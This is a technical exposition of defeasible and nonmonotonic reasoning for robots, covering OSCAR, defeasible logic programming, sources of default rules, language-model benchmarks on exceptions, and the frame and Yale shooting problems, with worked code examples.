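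Collective defeat also keeps a searching robot from ruling out every possible location. Suppose a trolley is in one of forty rooms, each equally likely. The trolley is very probably not in any given room, so the robot has a defeasible reason to rule that room out. If it ruled out all forty, it would contradict its knowledge that the trolley is in one of them. But the reasons for ruling out any thirty-nine rooms together support the conclusion that the trolley is in the remaining one. Each argument for ruling out a room is therefore rebutted, and the robot rules out none of them. Pollock discusses the same puzzle with a million lottery tickets.

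An argument can attack itself, as when a robot's camera reads a label stating that this camera misreads labels. If the robot believes the label, it has an undercutting defeater for its reason to believe it. The steps cannot all be marked consistently as defeated or undefeated, so Pollock leaves the problematic ones unmarked and keeps everything that does not depend on them, including the fact that the camera reported those words. In default logic, the same pattern leaves no extension.

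### The OSCAR reasoner

OSCAR records all the arguments it has built so far, and the attacks between them, in a network that Pollock calls an *inference graph*. Pollock explains in *OSCAR* that the program first builds arguments without taking defeaters into account, then uses the graph to compute which conclusions are currently undefeated.

OSCAR accepts the conclusions its arguments so far support and withdraws a conclusion if it finds a defeater for it. It has to work this way because it reasons in full first-order logic, where a search for defeaters may never end. A program can list every theorem of first-order logic, but no program can confirm, for every statement that is not a theorem, that it is not one. A reasoner that waited for proof that no defeater exists would therefore never reach many good conclusions.

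Pollock calls a conclusion *justified* if it survives in the graph built so far, and *warranted* if it would survive after all possible reasoning. OSCAR acts on justified conclusions. Its reasoning is "doubly defeasible", since either a new observation or further reasoning about old information can overturn a conclusion. A robot running such a program could set off towards a door and turn back halfway because it had only then worked out, from information it already had, that the door would be locked. Pollock accepted that OSCAR would sometimes act differently than it would have with more time to reason.

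### Defeasible logic programming

Defeasible logic programming, or DeLP, restricts its language to simple statements, such as "d1 is open" and "d1 is not open", so that the program can finish checking a conclusion. García and Simari, in *Defeasible Logic Programming An Argumentative Approach*, divide a program into facts, *strict* rules that have no exceptions, and *defeasible* rules that may have them. The program finds the exceptions by looking for counterarguments, so a defeasible rule, unlike a default rule, contains no consistency check.

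An argument in DeLP is a set of defeasible rules that, together with the facts and strict rules, leads to the conclusion without producing a contradiction. It cannot include unnecessary rules. Another argument attacks it by contradicting its conclusion or any intermediate step.

The program then compares the attacker with the part it attacks, normally by *specificity*. One argument is more specific than another if any information that activates the first also activates the second, but not vice versa. If the attacker is more specific, it is a *proper defeater*. If neither is more specific, it is a *blocking defeater*. If the attacker is less specific, the program ignores it.

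To decide whether to accept a conclusion, the program builds a tree with an argument for the conclusion at the root. Below each argument it places all of that argument's defeaters. It then marks the tree from the bottom up. An argument is undefeated if there is nothing below it or if every argument directly below it is defeated. If the root is undefeated, the conclusion is *warranted*.

Three restrictions keep the disputes finite and fair. No argument, or part of one, may return later in the same line of attack and reply. Arguments on the same side may not contradict one another. Only a proper defeater may answer a blocking defeater. García and Simari illustrate the last restriction with Hobbes, a baby tiger kept as a pet. Being a tiger is a reason to think him dangerous, while being a baby and being a pet are each reasons to think he is not. Without the restriction, Hobbes would be judged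 not dangerous just because two weak reasons outnumber one.

DeLP gives one of four answers to a question:

- *yes*, if the statement is warranted;
- *no*, if its negation is warranted;
- *undecided*, if neither is;
- *unknown*, if the program never mentions the statement.

### The fire door, step by step

Some fire doors have a magnet that holds them open until the alarm sounds. A DeLP program for the building could therefore be:

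```
fire(d1).    door(d2).
door(X)   <- fire(X).
open(X)   -< door(X).
~open(X)  -< fire(X).
open(X)   -< fire(X), magnet(X).
```

The sign `<-` marks a strict rule, `-<` a defeasible one, and `~` means "not". Nothing in the program ranks the rules. When the robot asks whether d1 is open, the program proceeds as follows:

1. It finds argument A: d1 is a fire door, so it is a door, so it is open.
2. It finds a counterargument, B: d1 is a fire door, so it is not open.
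3. It compares them. The information that d1 is a fire door sets B going, and also A, through the strict rule. The information that d1 is a door sets only A going. B is therefore more specific, and is a proper defeater of A.
4. It looks for defeaters of B. A is less specific, and the magnet rule cannot apply, because no fact mentions a magnet on d1. So B is undefeated and A is defeated.
5. It finds no other argument for "d1 is open", so it tries "d1 is not open". B supports this and has no defeater, so the answer is *no*.

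For d2 the answer is *yes*, since there is no argument against its being open.

Now suppose someone tells the robot that d1 has a magnet, which adds the fact `magnet(d1)`. The last rule yields argument C: d1 is a fire door with a magnet, so it is open. C is more specific than B because "fire door with a magnet" activates both arguments, while "fire door" activates only B. The tree now runs from A down to B, then to C. C has no defeater, so B is defeated and A is undefeated again. The answer changes to *yes* with no change to the rules.

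C alone would have been enough here, since it also supports the conclusion that d1 is open. Reinstatement matters more when the last argument isn't about doors. Suppose corridor doors are normally open but normally closed during an exam, and the timetable lists an exam. The argument from the exam defeats the argument that door d4 is open. If a corrected timetable gives a more specific reason to believe there is no exam, it defeats the argument for "closed" at its middle step, that there is an exam, and the robot again expects d4 to be open.

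The basic form of DeLP has rebutting defeaters but no undercutting ones. If a programmer wrote the rule "a cup that looks red under a red lamp is not red", the robot would conclude that the cup is not red even though it might be. García and Simari's extension with `not` solves this. The rule becomes "a cup that looks red is red, if there is *not* a red lamp", where `not` means that the presence of a red lamp is not warranted. An argument that there is a red lamp then defeats the conclusion that the cup is red without supporting the conclusion that it is not.

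### Explanations, ties and cost

Argument systems make it easier for a robot to explain its conclusions. A DeLP tree contains the objections to a conclusion and the replies to them, so the robot can report that it expects d1 to be open because the magnet overrides the usual rule for fire doors. OSCAR prints a numbered argument in which each line names the rule and the earlier lines it came from, as the sample output in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The OSCAR Project* shows. An answer set is only a list of conclusions. The markers for applied and blocked rules in the cup-fetching program record part of how the conclusions were reached, but the programmer has to write them in.

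The systems also treat ties differently. Suppose one colleague says the trolley is in the north wing and another, equally reliable, says it is in the south wing, and both wings are upstairs. Suppose also that the timetable lists an exam but the porter says there is none, and the robot has no reason to trust one over the other.

| Question | Default logic, skeptical | OSCAR | DeLP |
|---|---|---|---|
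| Is the trolley in the north wing? | No conclusion | No conclusion | Undecided |
| Is the trolley upstairs? | Yes | No conclusion | Undecided |
| Is door d4 open? | No conclusion | No conclusion | Yes |

Under default logic, the robot concludes that the trolley is upstairs because this holds in both extensions. Pollock required a single argument that survives every marking, and here each argument fails in one of them. His requirement is safer if the colleagues' disagreement casts doubt on both reports, since the trolley could then be in the basement. If the robot knows that one of the colleagues must be right, it should record that as a fact, and it will then conclude under all three systems that the trolley is upstairs.

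In DeLP, the porter's word blocks the argument based on the exam, so nothing defeats the ordinary presumption that d4 is open. García and Simari regard this as an advantage, because doubt about one question does not spread to others. For a robot it is risky, since there may well be an exam behind the door.

García and Simari later joined Prakken, a critic of this feature, to write *A Comparative Study of Some Central Notions of ASPIC+ and DeLP* (2019). They argue that DeLP's notion of warrant sometimes gives counterintuitive results, and that the set of arguments it accepts may fail to defend its own members. This happens with d4, where the only reply to the argument from the exam is the porter's word, which DeLP does not accept. They propose a variant with *grounded semantics*, which accepts the arguments that nothing defeats, then those that the accepted arguments defend, and so on until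 it can add no more. This variant would leave d4 undecided.

The same paper warns that DeLP may not accept everything that follows by strict rules from conclusions it has accepted. Suppose a strict rule says that the robot can reach the third floor if the lift works and the corridor is clear. The robot has unopposed arguments for both conditions, but it also has a defeasible reason to think that the third floor is out of reach at night. DeLP answers *yes* for the lift and the corridor, but *undecided* for the third floor. A planner that checks each precondition separately would go ahead, while one that queries whether the robot can reach the third floor would not.

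In *An Analysis of the Computational Complexity of DeLP through Game Semantics*, Cecchi, Fillottrani and Simari showed that a program can check in polynomial time whether a given set of rules is an argument for a given conclusion. But to settle a dispute, the program must also find every relevant counterargument and compare each with the argument it attacks. The three authors suspect, but did not prove, that comparison by specificity is intractable.

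Trees also grow quickly. If every argument has three defeaters and the tree extends four levels below the root, it holds 121 arguments. García and Simari's procedure stops examining an argument as soon as it finds one undefeated defeater. In the best case, it can confirm that the root is undefeated after examining only 25 arguments.

Comparing arguments is harder in richer languages. Gorogiannis and Hirsch, in *The complexity of the warranted formula problem in propositional argumentation*, studied arguments built in ordinary propositional logic and proved that deciding whether a claim is warranted is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and it contains all the classes discussed for default logic. Dimopoulos, Nebel and Toni (1999) found that replacing extensions with argument-based definitions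 does not make credulous reasoning in default logic easier in the worst case.

Faster worst-case reasoning is therefore not a reason to choose an argument-based system. In practice, DeLP does less work because it starts from the query. For a query about one door, it builds only the arguments that bear on that door, whereas an answer set solver normally works out conclusions for the whole building.

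### How to rank arguments

The program's conclusions depend heavily on how it ranks arguments, and researchers disagree about how it should. The main advantage of preferring the more specific argument is that the programmer doesn't have to rank rules by hand. But this method considers only the form of the rules, so it ignores whether one source of information is more reliable than another.

Explicit priorities between rules can express such differences. García and Simari accept them as an alternative, but object to systems that compare only the two rules that clash. Suppose top-floor doors are normally open, top-floor doors in quiet areas are normally closed, and the top floor is normally quiet. If the robot knows only that a door is on the top floor, both conclusions rest on that one fact, even though the second rule is more specific than the first. Comparing the whole arguments reveals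 this, and DeLP answers *undecided*.

Specificity also has trouble with presumptions, which DeLP represents as defeasible rules with no conditions. Suppose fire doors are normally closed, but normally open while a cleaner is at work, and the robot presumes that a cleaner is at work. The argument for "open" uses more information than the argument for "closed", but the presumption needs no facts to apply, so neither argument counts as more specific under the definition. García and Simari suggest preferring arguments based on facts to arguments based on presumptions. This leaves open how to rank arguments based on both, as most arguments in a robot's plan are.

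Pollock gave reasons numerical strengths. In his later systems, a defeater succeeds only if it is at least as strong as the step it attacks, so a robot can believe the more reliable of two witnesses. He found it hard to say how strengths should combine. He replaced his 1995 account in 2002, but later wrote that he had not yet built the new version into OSCAR.

Tohmé and Simari, in *Preferential Defeasibility*, keep specificity but let the user attach a value to each fact and rule. A conclusion takes the lowest value among the facts and rules used to derive it, and a more specific argument wins only if the information it starts from has at least as high a value as its rival's. In their example, the fact that Tweety is a penguin has the lowest value, so the argument that Tweety cannot fly no longer defeats the argument that Tweety flies because birds do. A robot could similarly give a low value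 to a fire-door sign that its camera read badly. However, the values can also stand for costs and benefits, or for a mere inclination to use certain information. A robot whose programmer gave high values to convenient facts could believe that a door is open because the route through it is short.

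## Where the default rules come from

Default logic, answer set programs and DeLP all compute what follows from rules that someone has supplied. The general part of a rule is usually easy to get, since almost anyone can report that textbooks are normally in the library. Exceptions are harder to get because an expert may overlook some, and the records of a robot's past trips contain only those it has already encountered.

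### Experts and fault analyses

Traditionally, an expert writes the rules by hand. Mohan Sridharan's group at the University of Edinburgh, which builds assistive agents on answer set programming, has the expert write three kinds of statement. In *Generic-to-Specific Reasoning and Learning for Scalable Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025), a *causal law* gives an effect of an action, a *state constraint* relates facts within a single state, and an *executability condition* states when an action is impossible. For the textbook task, an expert could write that going to the library puts the robot there, that a book in the gripper is wherever the robot is, and that the robot cannot pick up a book while holding another. A script translates these statements and the robot's observations into an extended form of answer set program, and adds routine parts such as closed-world assumptions.

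The expert tests the rules on cases with known answers. Contradictory rules often leave the program with no answer set, so the expert sees the problem at once. A missing rule is harder to notice because the program still runs, and somebody has to read the plan to find the mistake. In one task from *Enhancing Cognitive Robotics with Commonsense through LLM-Generated Preconditions and Subgoals* (2025), a robot fetches a bottle of beer from a fridge and opens the bottle. Two classical planners solved the task in seven steps and left the fridge open, because the task didn't require them to close it. A language model working alone produced eight steps, including closing the fridge.

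For equipment failures, engineers can search for exceptions more systematically with a fault analysis. They go through the robot part by part and record how each part can fail, what happens then, and which sensor reading would reveal it. Each entry gives an exception to a default. The gripper normally works unless its motor is drawing current and its fingers are not moving. Engineers can check such a rule by causing the fault in a simulator. The method suits emergency rules, such as those of the underwater robot discussed later in connection with choosing goals. It covers only the failures on the list, and two faults that each have a sensible rule may need a different response when they occur together. It also doesn't identify exceptions caused by people, such as locked doors and borrowed books.

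### Common sense collected from many people

Another way to get everyday knowledge is to ask many people for it. Psychologists compile *feature norms*, lists of the properties that people attribute to familiar things, and one collection covers 521 concepts. Volunteers have also contributed statements about homes and offices over the internet. The robot Dora, built by Hanheide and colleagues, drew on such data for its expectations about rooms and objects.

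Other people can check whether they agree with a statement, but their agreement does not settle whether a robot should presume it. Most of the statements are *generics*, sentences such as "birds fly" that generalize without a word like "all" or "most". Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, note that people accept "pit bulls attack children" although few pit bulls do. Volunteers might likewise agree that "students leave cups in the seminar room". A robot that turned this sentence into a default rule would search the seminar room for the cup of every student in the building. These errors cause wasted trips, and a programmer can find them by counting how often each presumption turned out to be true.

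### Rules learned from experience

A robot can learn some rules from its own records. Fu and Sridharan (2026) describe the group's latest system in *Hierarchical Compositionality for An Assistive AI Agent*, which addresses ambiguous requests such as "place a fruit on the table". Their agent describes each object by basic attributes from feature norms that people have validated, and groups attributes that occur together into concepts. It learns which concepts a user prefers from a short history of that user's behaviour. If a user regularly eats oranges in the afternoon, the agent can infer a preference for fruit and offer an apple instead of chips when the oranges run out. An answer set program combines these preferences with hand-written rules about actions, and the agent asks the user if it cannot settle on one object. In a simulated home, it consistently outperformed methods based on language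 models.

The preference for fruit is a defeasible conclusion from very little evidence, since the user may just like oranges. The mistake becomes clear when the user refuses the apple. Because the concepts are explicit, a programmer can inspect and correct them. An earlier system, described by Fu, Jauw and Sridharan (2025) in *Combining LLM, Non-monotonic Logical Reasoning, and Human-in-the-loop Feedback*, used a language model to predict the user's next tasks in general terms. The agent then reasoned about those predictions with its specific knowledge of the household and took feedback from a person.

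Other programs, such as ILASP and FastLAS, learn the answer set rules themselves. *An Unofficial FastLAS Tutorial* (2026) teaches programmers to use FastLAS. Such a learner takes a set of known facts and rules, a description of the rules it may consider, and examples of right and wrong conclusions. It looks for the set of rules that fits the examples with the lowest score, which is often the total length of the rules. Suppose a robot has recorded many open doors and two closed ones, both of them fire doors. The learner can add the exception "fire doors are closed". But if both closed doors also happen to be red, "red doors are closed" fits the records equally well and is just as short.

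Records can also make a default look safer than it is. If one door in seven were closed, a robot would have about a one in twenty chance of finding its first twenty doors open. Robots therefore learn rare exceptions last from experience, and some of these exceptions, such as a door that opens onto a staircase, are too dangerous to learn by trial.

### Testing language models on exceptions

Language models are trained on text that describes far more exceptions than any one robot will meet, so they are an obvious source of default rules. Several studies have tested whether they also reason correctly with generalizations and exceptions.

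*Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?* (2024) compared how language models and people reason about generics. The models handled exceptions much as people do, but their judgments of whether a generic was true often changed after they saw a supporting or unrelated example.

Allaway and McKeown (2025), in *Evaluating Defeasible Reasoning in LLMs with DEFREASING*, examined this weakness with about 95,000 questions generated automatically from 8,726 generics about animals. In a typical question, the premises are that cats sleep in trees and that a Wumox, an invented animal, is a cat, and the conclusion is that Wumoxes sleep in trees. The model must then judge whether one more piece of information makes the conclusion more likely, less likely or neither. Learning that cheetahs are cats that don't sleep in trees should make it less likely, while learning that dogs don't sleep in trees should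 make no difference.

The best of twelve models scored about 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives each of the three answers equal weight. Llama 3 correctly judged that exceptions weaken the conclusion at least 94 percent of the time, but it recognized irrelevant information in at most 2 percent of cases. GPT-4 recognized irrelevant information almost every time, but it hardly ever recognized that a supporting example strengthens a conclusion. Flawed questions account for some of the errors. On a sample of 390, people's answers matched the official ones only 79 percent of the time, partly because of odd exceptions such as "moose that have lost their teeth".

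Kirkpatrick and Sterken asked 28 models yes-or-no questions about 20 standard patterns of default reasoning, including conflicts between defaults and the rule that defaults about penguins override defaults about birds. To separate reasoning from memory, they repeated the questions with made-up kinds such as "zarpies". On the 15 patterns experts agree on, Claude 3 Opus answered 96.5 percent correctly and GPT-4 93.5 percent, while seven models did no better than guessing. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the better models' scores by 11 points on average, although GPT-4o improved.

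They also tested whether the models could distinguish reasonable inferences from deductive ones. Given that dogs have tails and David is a dog, it is reasonable to infer that David has a tail, but this does not follow deductively. On questions of this form, the models were right about the reasonable inference 80 percent of the time, but about the deductive one only 25 percent of the time. A model that confuses the two could write "doors are open" as a strict rule instead of a default.

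These tests used models from 2023 and 2024, and newer models are much stronger. Newer tests are harder and use programs to check the answers. In *ABD* (2026), a model is given several small worlds in which a default fails for some objects. It must write a single logical rule that identifies the exceptions in all of them, and a solver checks the rule. The stronger of the eleven frontier models tested wrote valid rules too often for validity alone to distinguish them, so the test also considers how compact the rules are. *DeFAb* (2026) builds its problems from public knowledge bases compiled over four decades. The model must explain an anomaly by overriding a default, and a program checks that the explanation leaves unrelated expectations intact. A robot that stopped assuming anything about doors after finding one closed would fail this check. Such tests are still scarce. According to *ArgGYM*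 (2026), which also checks answers by program, the means of testing and training models on defeasible reasoning lag well behind those for mathematics and code.

In *ABD* and *DeFAb*, the model is told what went wrong. Someone writing rules for a robot needs a different skill, thinking of exceptions before anything goes wrong. *Exploring Defeasibility in Causal Reasoning* (2024) measured a similar skill by asking for facts that would defeat a causal claim. GPT-3.5, now an old model, scored 10.7 points below people.

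### From a description in English to a plan

A language model can draft a plan while an expert writes the rules. *Improving Efficiency of Answer Set Planning with Rough Solutions* (Lin, Wu et al., 2025) applies this approach to household tasks in VirtualHome, a simulated home. Its system, CLMASP, uses an answer set solver to fill in steps missing from the draft, such as plugging in a washing machine before switching it on, based on hand-written rules about what each action requires. The share of plans the simulated robot could execute rose from under 10 percent to nearly 90 percent. The draft also speeds up the solver, which no longer has to consider every object in the house. Together with other improvements, this cut the average planning time from over two hours to under five seconds.

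In other systems, the model writes the rules too. Ishay and Lee (2025), in *LLM+AL*, had a model write in an *action language*, a notation close to English for describing actions, which a program called Cplus2ASP can reason with. One of their examples was McCarthy's puzzle of the missionaries and cannibals. The system works as follows:

1. The user describes the problem and the goal in English.
2. The model chooses the vocabulary, such as the boat, its location and the action of crossing.
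3. The model writes down the relevant knowledge in English. Some of it comes from the description, such as the rule that cannibals must not outnumber missionaries. The rest is common sense, such as "crossing a vessel causes the location of the vessel to change".
4. The model translates each sentence into a formal rule. That sentence becomes `cross(V) causes loc(V)=Loc if going(V)=Loc`.
5. The reasoner runs the rules without any starting situation or goal. If it reports an error, the model revises the program and tries again.
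6. The model writes small test questions and predicts whether each has a solution. For example, it predicts that no plan can put too many people in the boat.
7. The reasoner runs the tests and the real problem. The model compares the results with its predictions, and corrects the program or accepts it.

The plan is the accepted program's solution to the real problem. Ishay and Lee tried the system on 30 puzzles, many of them variations McCarthy designed to test how well a program handles new information. Before any revision, 7 of the 30 programs ran without syntax errors and 5 gave the right answer. After revision, 26 ran and 15 were right. The others needed a few corrections by hand.

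In *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, Ishay and Lee (2026) dropped the action language and had newer models write answer set programs directly, with a short reference guide to the notation. On questions about which skeptical conclusions follow from defaults and exceptions, average accuracy rose from 59 percent for the models alone to 90.5 percent with the solver. When the models wrote for a solver without default negation, they scored about 36 percent, little better than guessing among three answers, so the choice of formal language matters a great deal for defaults. On another test, where the text stated which rule had priority, the solver gave no overall gain.

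### What the solver catches

Solvers are good at catching syntax errors. *Intermediate Languages Matter* (2025) describes ChatGPT writing `-not`, an illegal mixture of the two kinds of negation, which stops the solver with an error message. A well-formed rule with the wrong meaning produces no such message. *Improving Symbolic Translation of Language Models for Logical Reasoning* (2026) notes that parsers and theorem provers cannot detect these errors, so researchers have to infer them from wrong final answers. A robot at work cannot do the same because it has no correct answers to compare against.

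Ishay and Lee's counts from 2026 show the difference. They cover the faulty programs that four models wrote for three sets of logic puzzles:

| What was wrong with the final program | Without revision | With revision |
|---|---|---|
| It did not compile | 360 | 18 |
| It ran out of time | 17 | 9 |
| It had no answer set | 116 | 104 |
| It had a wrong answer set | 117 | 127 |

Revision removed nearly all the errors of form but left the errors of meaning almost unchanged. In an earlier system by the same researchers, revision reduced the number of missing rules only from 16 to 12. The model also decides when to stop revising, and it can approve a wrong answer. The share of approved answers that were wrong ranged from 5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 37 percent for DeepSeek V3. A language model also should not replace the solver in checking whether an answer set is correct. In one example from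 *Can LLMs Solve ASP Problems?* (2025), o3-mini rejected a correct answer set because it dropped a minus sign when copying a rule.

A small example shows how a missing exception gets past all these checks. Suppose a librarian tells a language model that readers have normally finished with the books they leave on a table, unless they are still sitting there, and that the robot should take finished books away. The librarian forgets to mention that readers who go to lunch leave a note on their book. The robot's camera supplies the facts in the first two lines, and the model writes the rest:

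```
on_table(b1).  on_table(b2).  on_table(b3).
reader_at(b1).  note(b2).
finished(X)  :- on_table(X), not -finished(X).
-finished(X) :- reader_at(X).
take(X)      :- finished(X).
```

The program compiles and has exactly one answer set, in which the robot takes b2 and b3. It therefore takes away the book with the note. The note is among the facts, but no rule mentions notes, so it has no effect. A test question about taking a book from under a reader's nose would give the expected answer, that the robot leaves it alone. A question about a book with a note would reveal the problem, but a model that thought of asking it would probably have written the rule as well. The missing line is:

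```
-finished(X) :- note(X).
```

With this line added, the robot takes only b3.

If the model had instead written the default as a strict rule, by leaving out `not -finished(X)`, the program would derive that b1 is both finished and not finished. It would then have no answer set, and the solver would report the failure immediately. But this happens only when a reader is sitting at one of the books, so a test on an empty reading room would not reveal the error.

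A programmer can catch the missing rule about notes by listing every kind of fact that no rule uses. Here the list would include `note`, but only if the camera software reports notes. It also helps if someone other than the rules' author writes the test cases, preferably a person who works in the reading room and knows what readers do at lunchtime.

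## Predicting what an action changes and what stays the same

To check a plan, a planner has to work out the state of the world after every step. Suppose the robot picks up the textbook in the library, walks to the seminar room and hands the book over. The rule for walking implies that the robot is now in the seminar room. But the handover works only if the robot is still holding the book, and the rule for walking doesn't cover that.

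Predicting what an action changes and what stays the same is known as the frame problem. In ordinary logic, a sentence about where walking takes the robot doesn't determine whether walking also empties its gripper. McCarthy and Hayes addressed this with *frame axioms*, one for each thing that an action does not affect. Because most actions leave most properties unchanged, M actions and N properties require almost M × N of these axioms, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*. A robot with 20 kinds of action and 500 properties would need nearly 10,000. According to Pollock's *Perceiving and Reasoning about a Changing World*, early systems spent most of their resources proving that things had not changed.

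The handover also raises the qualification problem, since nobody can list everything that might prevent it. For example, the person might have both hands full, or a fire alarm might have just emptied the room. McCarthy's best-known example is a car that won't start because there is a banana in its tailpipe. Most drivers have never heard of this, yet they usually predict correctly that their car will start.

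The *ramification problem* concerns indirect effects. In the encyclopedia's example, a robot takes a tea-cup out of a cupboard. If a spoon is resting in the cup, the spoon leaves the cupboard too. A programmer can't list the spoon's movement among the effects of picking up a cup, because the spoon moves only if it is in the cup.

Planners in the STRIPS tradition get around the frame problem by giving each action a list of facts to add and a list of facts to delete, and leaving all other records unchanged. This convention is fast and works well in a small domain, but it misses any change that nobody listed. If an action also moves a spoon out of the cupboard, the planner still records the spoon as being there unless the action's lists mention it. The convention is also part of the planner's code and not one of the robot's rules, so the robot cannot weigh it against its other presumptions.

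Researchers therefore tried to state this as a default, called *inertia*, that a fluent keeps its value unless something changes it. Reiter had suggested such a rule when he introduced default logic.

### The Yale shooting problem

Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tested the idea on a story in which everyone agrees about the right answer. It concerns a gun and a man whom later papers call Fred. Their theory consists of four statements:

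1. Fred is alive at the start.
2. After someone loads the gun, it is loaded.
3. If someone shoots while the gun is loaded, Fred is dead afterwards, and the shooting is an exception to the persistence of "Fred is alive".
4. A fact that holds before an event also holds after it, unless the event is an exception for that fact.

There is also one default rule: for every combination of fact, event and moment, presume that the event is not an exception. Someone loads the gun, waits, and shoots. The wait represents a period in which nothing of interest happens.

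Reasoning forwards in time gives the expected result. Nothing suggests that loading the gun harms Fred, so he is still alive afterwards. Nothing suggests that waiting unloads the gun, so it is still loaded when it is fired. Statement 3 then applies, and Fred dies.

But a program can apply the default rule in any order, so it may begin with the shot. It presumes that the shooting is not an exception for "Fred is alive". By statement 3, read in reverse, the gun was then not loaded when the shot came. The gun was loaded before the wait, so by statement 4, also read in reverse, the waiting was an exception. The gun became unloaded while nothing happened, and Fred survives. Both lines of reasoning end in an extension, a set of beliefs that the rules support:

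| Moment | Intended extension | Unwanted extension |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Alive | Alive |
| After loading | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun loaded |
| After waiting | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun not loaded |
| After shooting | Dead | Alive |
| The only exception | Shooting ends Fred's life | Waiting unloads the gun |

Each extension contains exactly one exception, so counting exceptions does not favour either. Hanks and McDermott accepted only skeptical conclusions, those that hold in every extension. By that standard, a program can conclude that Fred is alive until the shot, but afterwards only that he is alive or dead.

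The robot with the textbook has the same problem. Picking up the book corresponds to loading the gun, walking corresponds to waiting, and handing over the book corresponds to shooting. In the unwanted extension, the book disappears from the gripper during the walk and the person ends up without it. A planner that required its goal to hold in every extension would reject a good plan.

Hanks and McDermott found the same result in default logic, in circumscription and in McDermott's own nonmonotonic logic, and when they used a different notation for time. They were surprised because the theory has only one default rule, whereas conflicts usually involve two rules with opposite conclusions, as in the fire door example. Here, presuming that one event is normal forces another to be abnormal.

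They concluded that these logics could not express the preference people apply to the story. They also doubted that a simple extension of classical logic would capture an important part of everyday reasoning, as the logics' proponents had hoped. This was a setback for planning because researchers had long assumed that nonmonotonic logic would solve the frame problem, and almost every plan with more than one step needs the result of one step to last until another step uses it.

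### Testing the replies

Many researchers proposed repairs over the next few years. Baker and Ginsberg (1989), in *Temporal Projection and Explanation*, wrote that most of these repairs were flawed. They used a companion story, the "murder mystery", in which nobody knows at the start whether the gun is loaded. Someone shoots and then waits, and at the end Fred is dead. People conclude that the gun was loaded, so a good repair should let a program do the same.

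One repair is to prefer outcomes in which changes happen as late as possible. Hanks and McDermott noticed that making presumptions in chronological order has this effect and produces the intended extension, and Yoav Shoham built a logic on the preference. It works in the shooting story, because the unintended outcome requires an earlier change, the gun becoming unloaded before the shot. In the murder mystery, it wrongly places Fred's death during the wait, because that is the latest he could have died. Preferring early changes instead places his death at the shot, but it still doesn't imply that the gun was loaded.

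Pollock discusses another counterexample, by Henry Kautz. In a robot version, the robot parks a trolley at nine and finds it gone at noon, and the porter says that somebody took it at either ten or eleven. The robot has no reason to favour either time, but a program that prefers late changes concludes that somebody took the trolley at eleven.

Other researchers had the programmer state causes explicitly. Shooting a loaded gun causes Fred to die, and nothing changes without a cause. No rule makes waiting a cause of the gun becoming unloaded, so it stays loaded and Fred dies. In the murder mystery, only a loaded gun could have caused the death, so the program correctly concludes that the gun was loaded.

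Causal rules can lead to wrong conclusions about indirect effects. Suppose "dead" is a separate fluent, and the programmer adds that Fred is dead exactly when he is not alive. The program should infer that shooting causes "dead". But if it selects the smallest set of causal rules that fits, it may instead infer that loading the gun kills Fred. Baker and Ginsberg found none of the suggested remedies completely satisfactory.

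Their own proposal attaches exceptions to states instead of moments in a history. The shooting story has four possible states, since Fred is alive or dead and the gun is loaded or not. They assume that every possible state occurs in some situation, including the one in which Fred is alive and the gun is loaded. Shooting in that state kills Fred, so the theory contains this exception whatever happens in the story, and using it after the wait adds no new exception. If waiting unloaded the gun, that would be an additional exception, so the program rejects it and concludes that Fred dies. The proposal also handles the murder mystery correctly, because a death during the wait would need an additional exception too.

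The method requires the programmer to say which fluents make up a complete state, but Baker and Ginsberg acknowledged that a general planner has to work with states it knows only in part. The method also handles surprises awkwardly. If the trolley vanishes while the robot waits, waiting becomes an exception for that state, so the program can no longer presume that a trolley will stay put when the robot waits in that state again.

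Reiter (1991), in *The frame problem in the situation calculus*, did without defaults. He wrote one *successor state axiom* for each fluent, which lists everything that can make the fluent true or false. If do(a, s) stands for the situation after action a in situation s, the shooting story needs two:

loaded(do(a, s)) ↔ a = load ∨ loaded(s)

alive(do(a, s)) ↔ alive(s) ∧ ¬(a = shoot ∧ loaded(s))

The gun is loaded after an action exactly when the action loaded it or it was already loaded. Fred is alive after an action exactly when he was alive before it and the action was not shooting with a loaded gun. Using ordinary deduction, we can conclude from these axioms that the gun stays loaded during the wait and that Fred dies, and we can also solve the murder mystery. A robot with 500 fluents needs 500 such axioms instead of nearly 10,000 frame axioms.

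Reiter subtitled the paper "a simple solution (sometimes)". In its basic form, the method covers only actions with definite results and no indirect effects. Each axiom must also list every cause of change in the fact it describes. If the axiom for the trolley's location mentions only the robot's own actions, the theory becomes contradictory when the robot finds the trolley missing. Pollock objects that nobody can write a true axiom of this kind for a real action, because striking a match also displaces air and very slightly lights up Alpha Centauri.

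Thielscher (1998), in *Towards State Update Axioms*, adds that successor state axioms shorten the description but not the reasoning. To find out whether a book is still on its shelf after a hundred actions, a program may have to apply the axiom for the book's location a hundred times.

### Inertia in an answer set program

The unwanted extension depends on reading statements 3 and 4 in reverse, which the rules of an answer set program do not allow. Written as such a program, the story has only the intended outcome:

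```
step(0..2).
holds(alive,0).
occurs(load,0).  occurs(wait,1).  occurs(shoot,2).
holds(loaded,T+1) :- occurs(load,T).
-holds(alive,T+1) :- occurs(shoot,T), holds(loaded,T).
holds(F,T+1)  :- step(T), holds(F,T), not -holds(F,T+1).
-holds(F,T+1) :- step(T), -holds(F,T), not holds(F,T+1).
```

The last two lines are the inertia rules. A fluent that holds at one step also holds at the next unless the program derives that it doesn't, and a false fluent stays false unless the program derives that it holds. For the gun to be unloaded after the wait, some rule would have to derive `-holds(loaded,2)`. Only the last line could do so, and it requires the gun to be unloaded already at step 1. The solver therefore finds one answer set, in which Fred is dead at step 3.

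If the programmer adds the reversed rule, that the gun was not loaded if Fred is alive after the shot, the problem returns and the solver finds two answer sets. In default logic, writing the effects of actions as one-way rules without a justification, instead of as logical sentences, also removes the unwanted extension.

According to Baral and Gelfond (2005), this approach solves the frame problem simply for a broad class of domains, without the unintended models that spoiled the early attempts with circumscription. Lifschitz's *Logic Programming Solution to the Frame Problem* applies the same kind of rule to signals on wires, so that a wire keeps its value unless the program derives a different one. In a debate edited by Sandewall (1998), Pat Hayes wrote that the shooting problem did not seem like a problem to him. Murray Shanahan replied that people should separate the story from the difficulty,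 which arises only under certain approaches to the frame problem.

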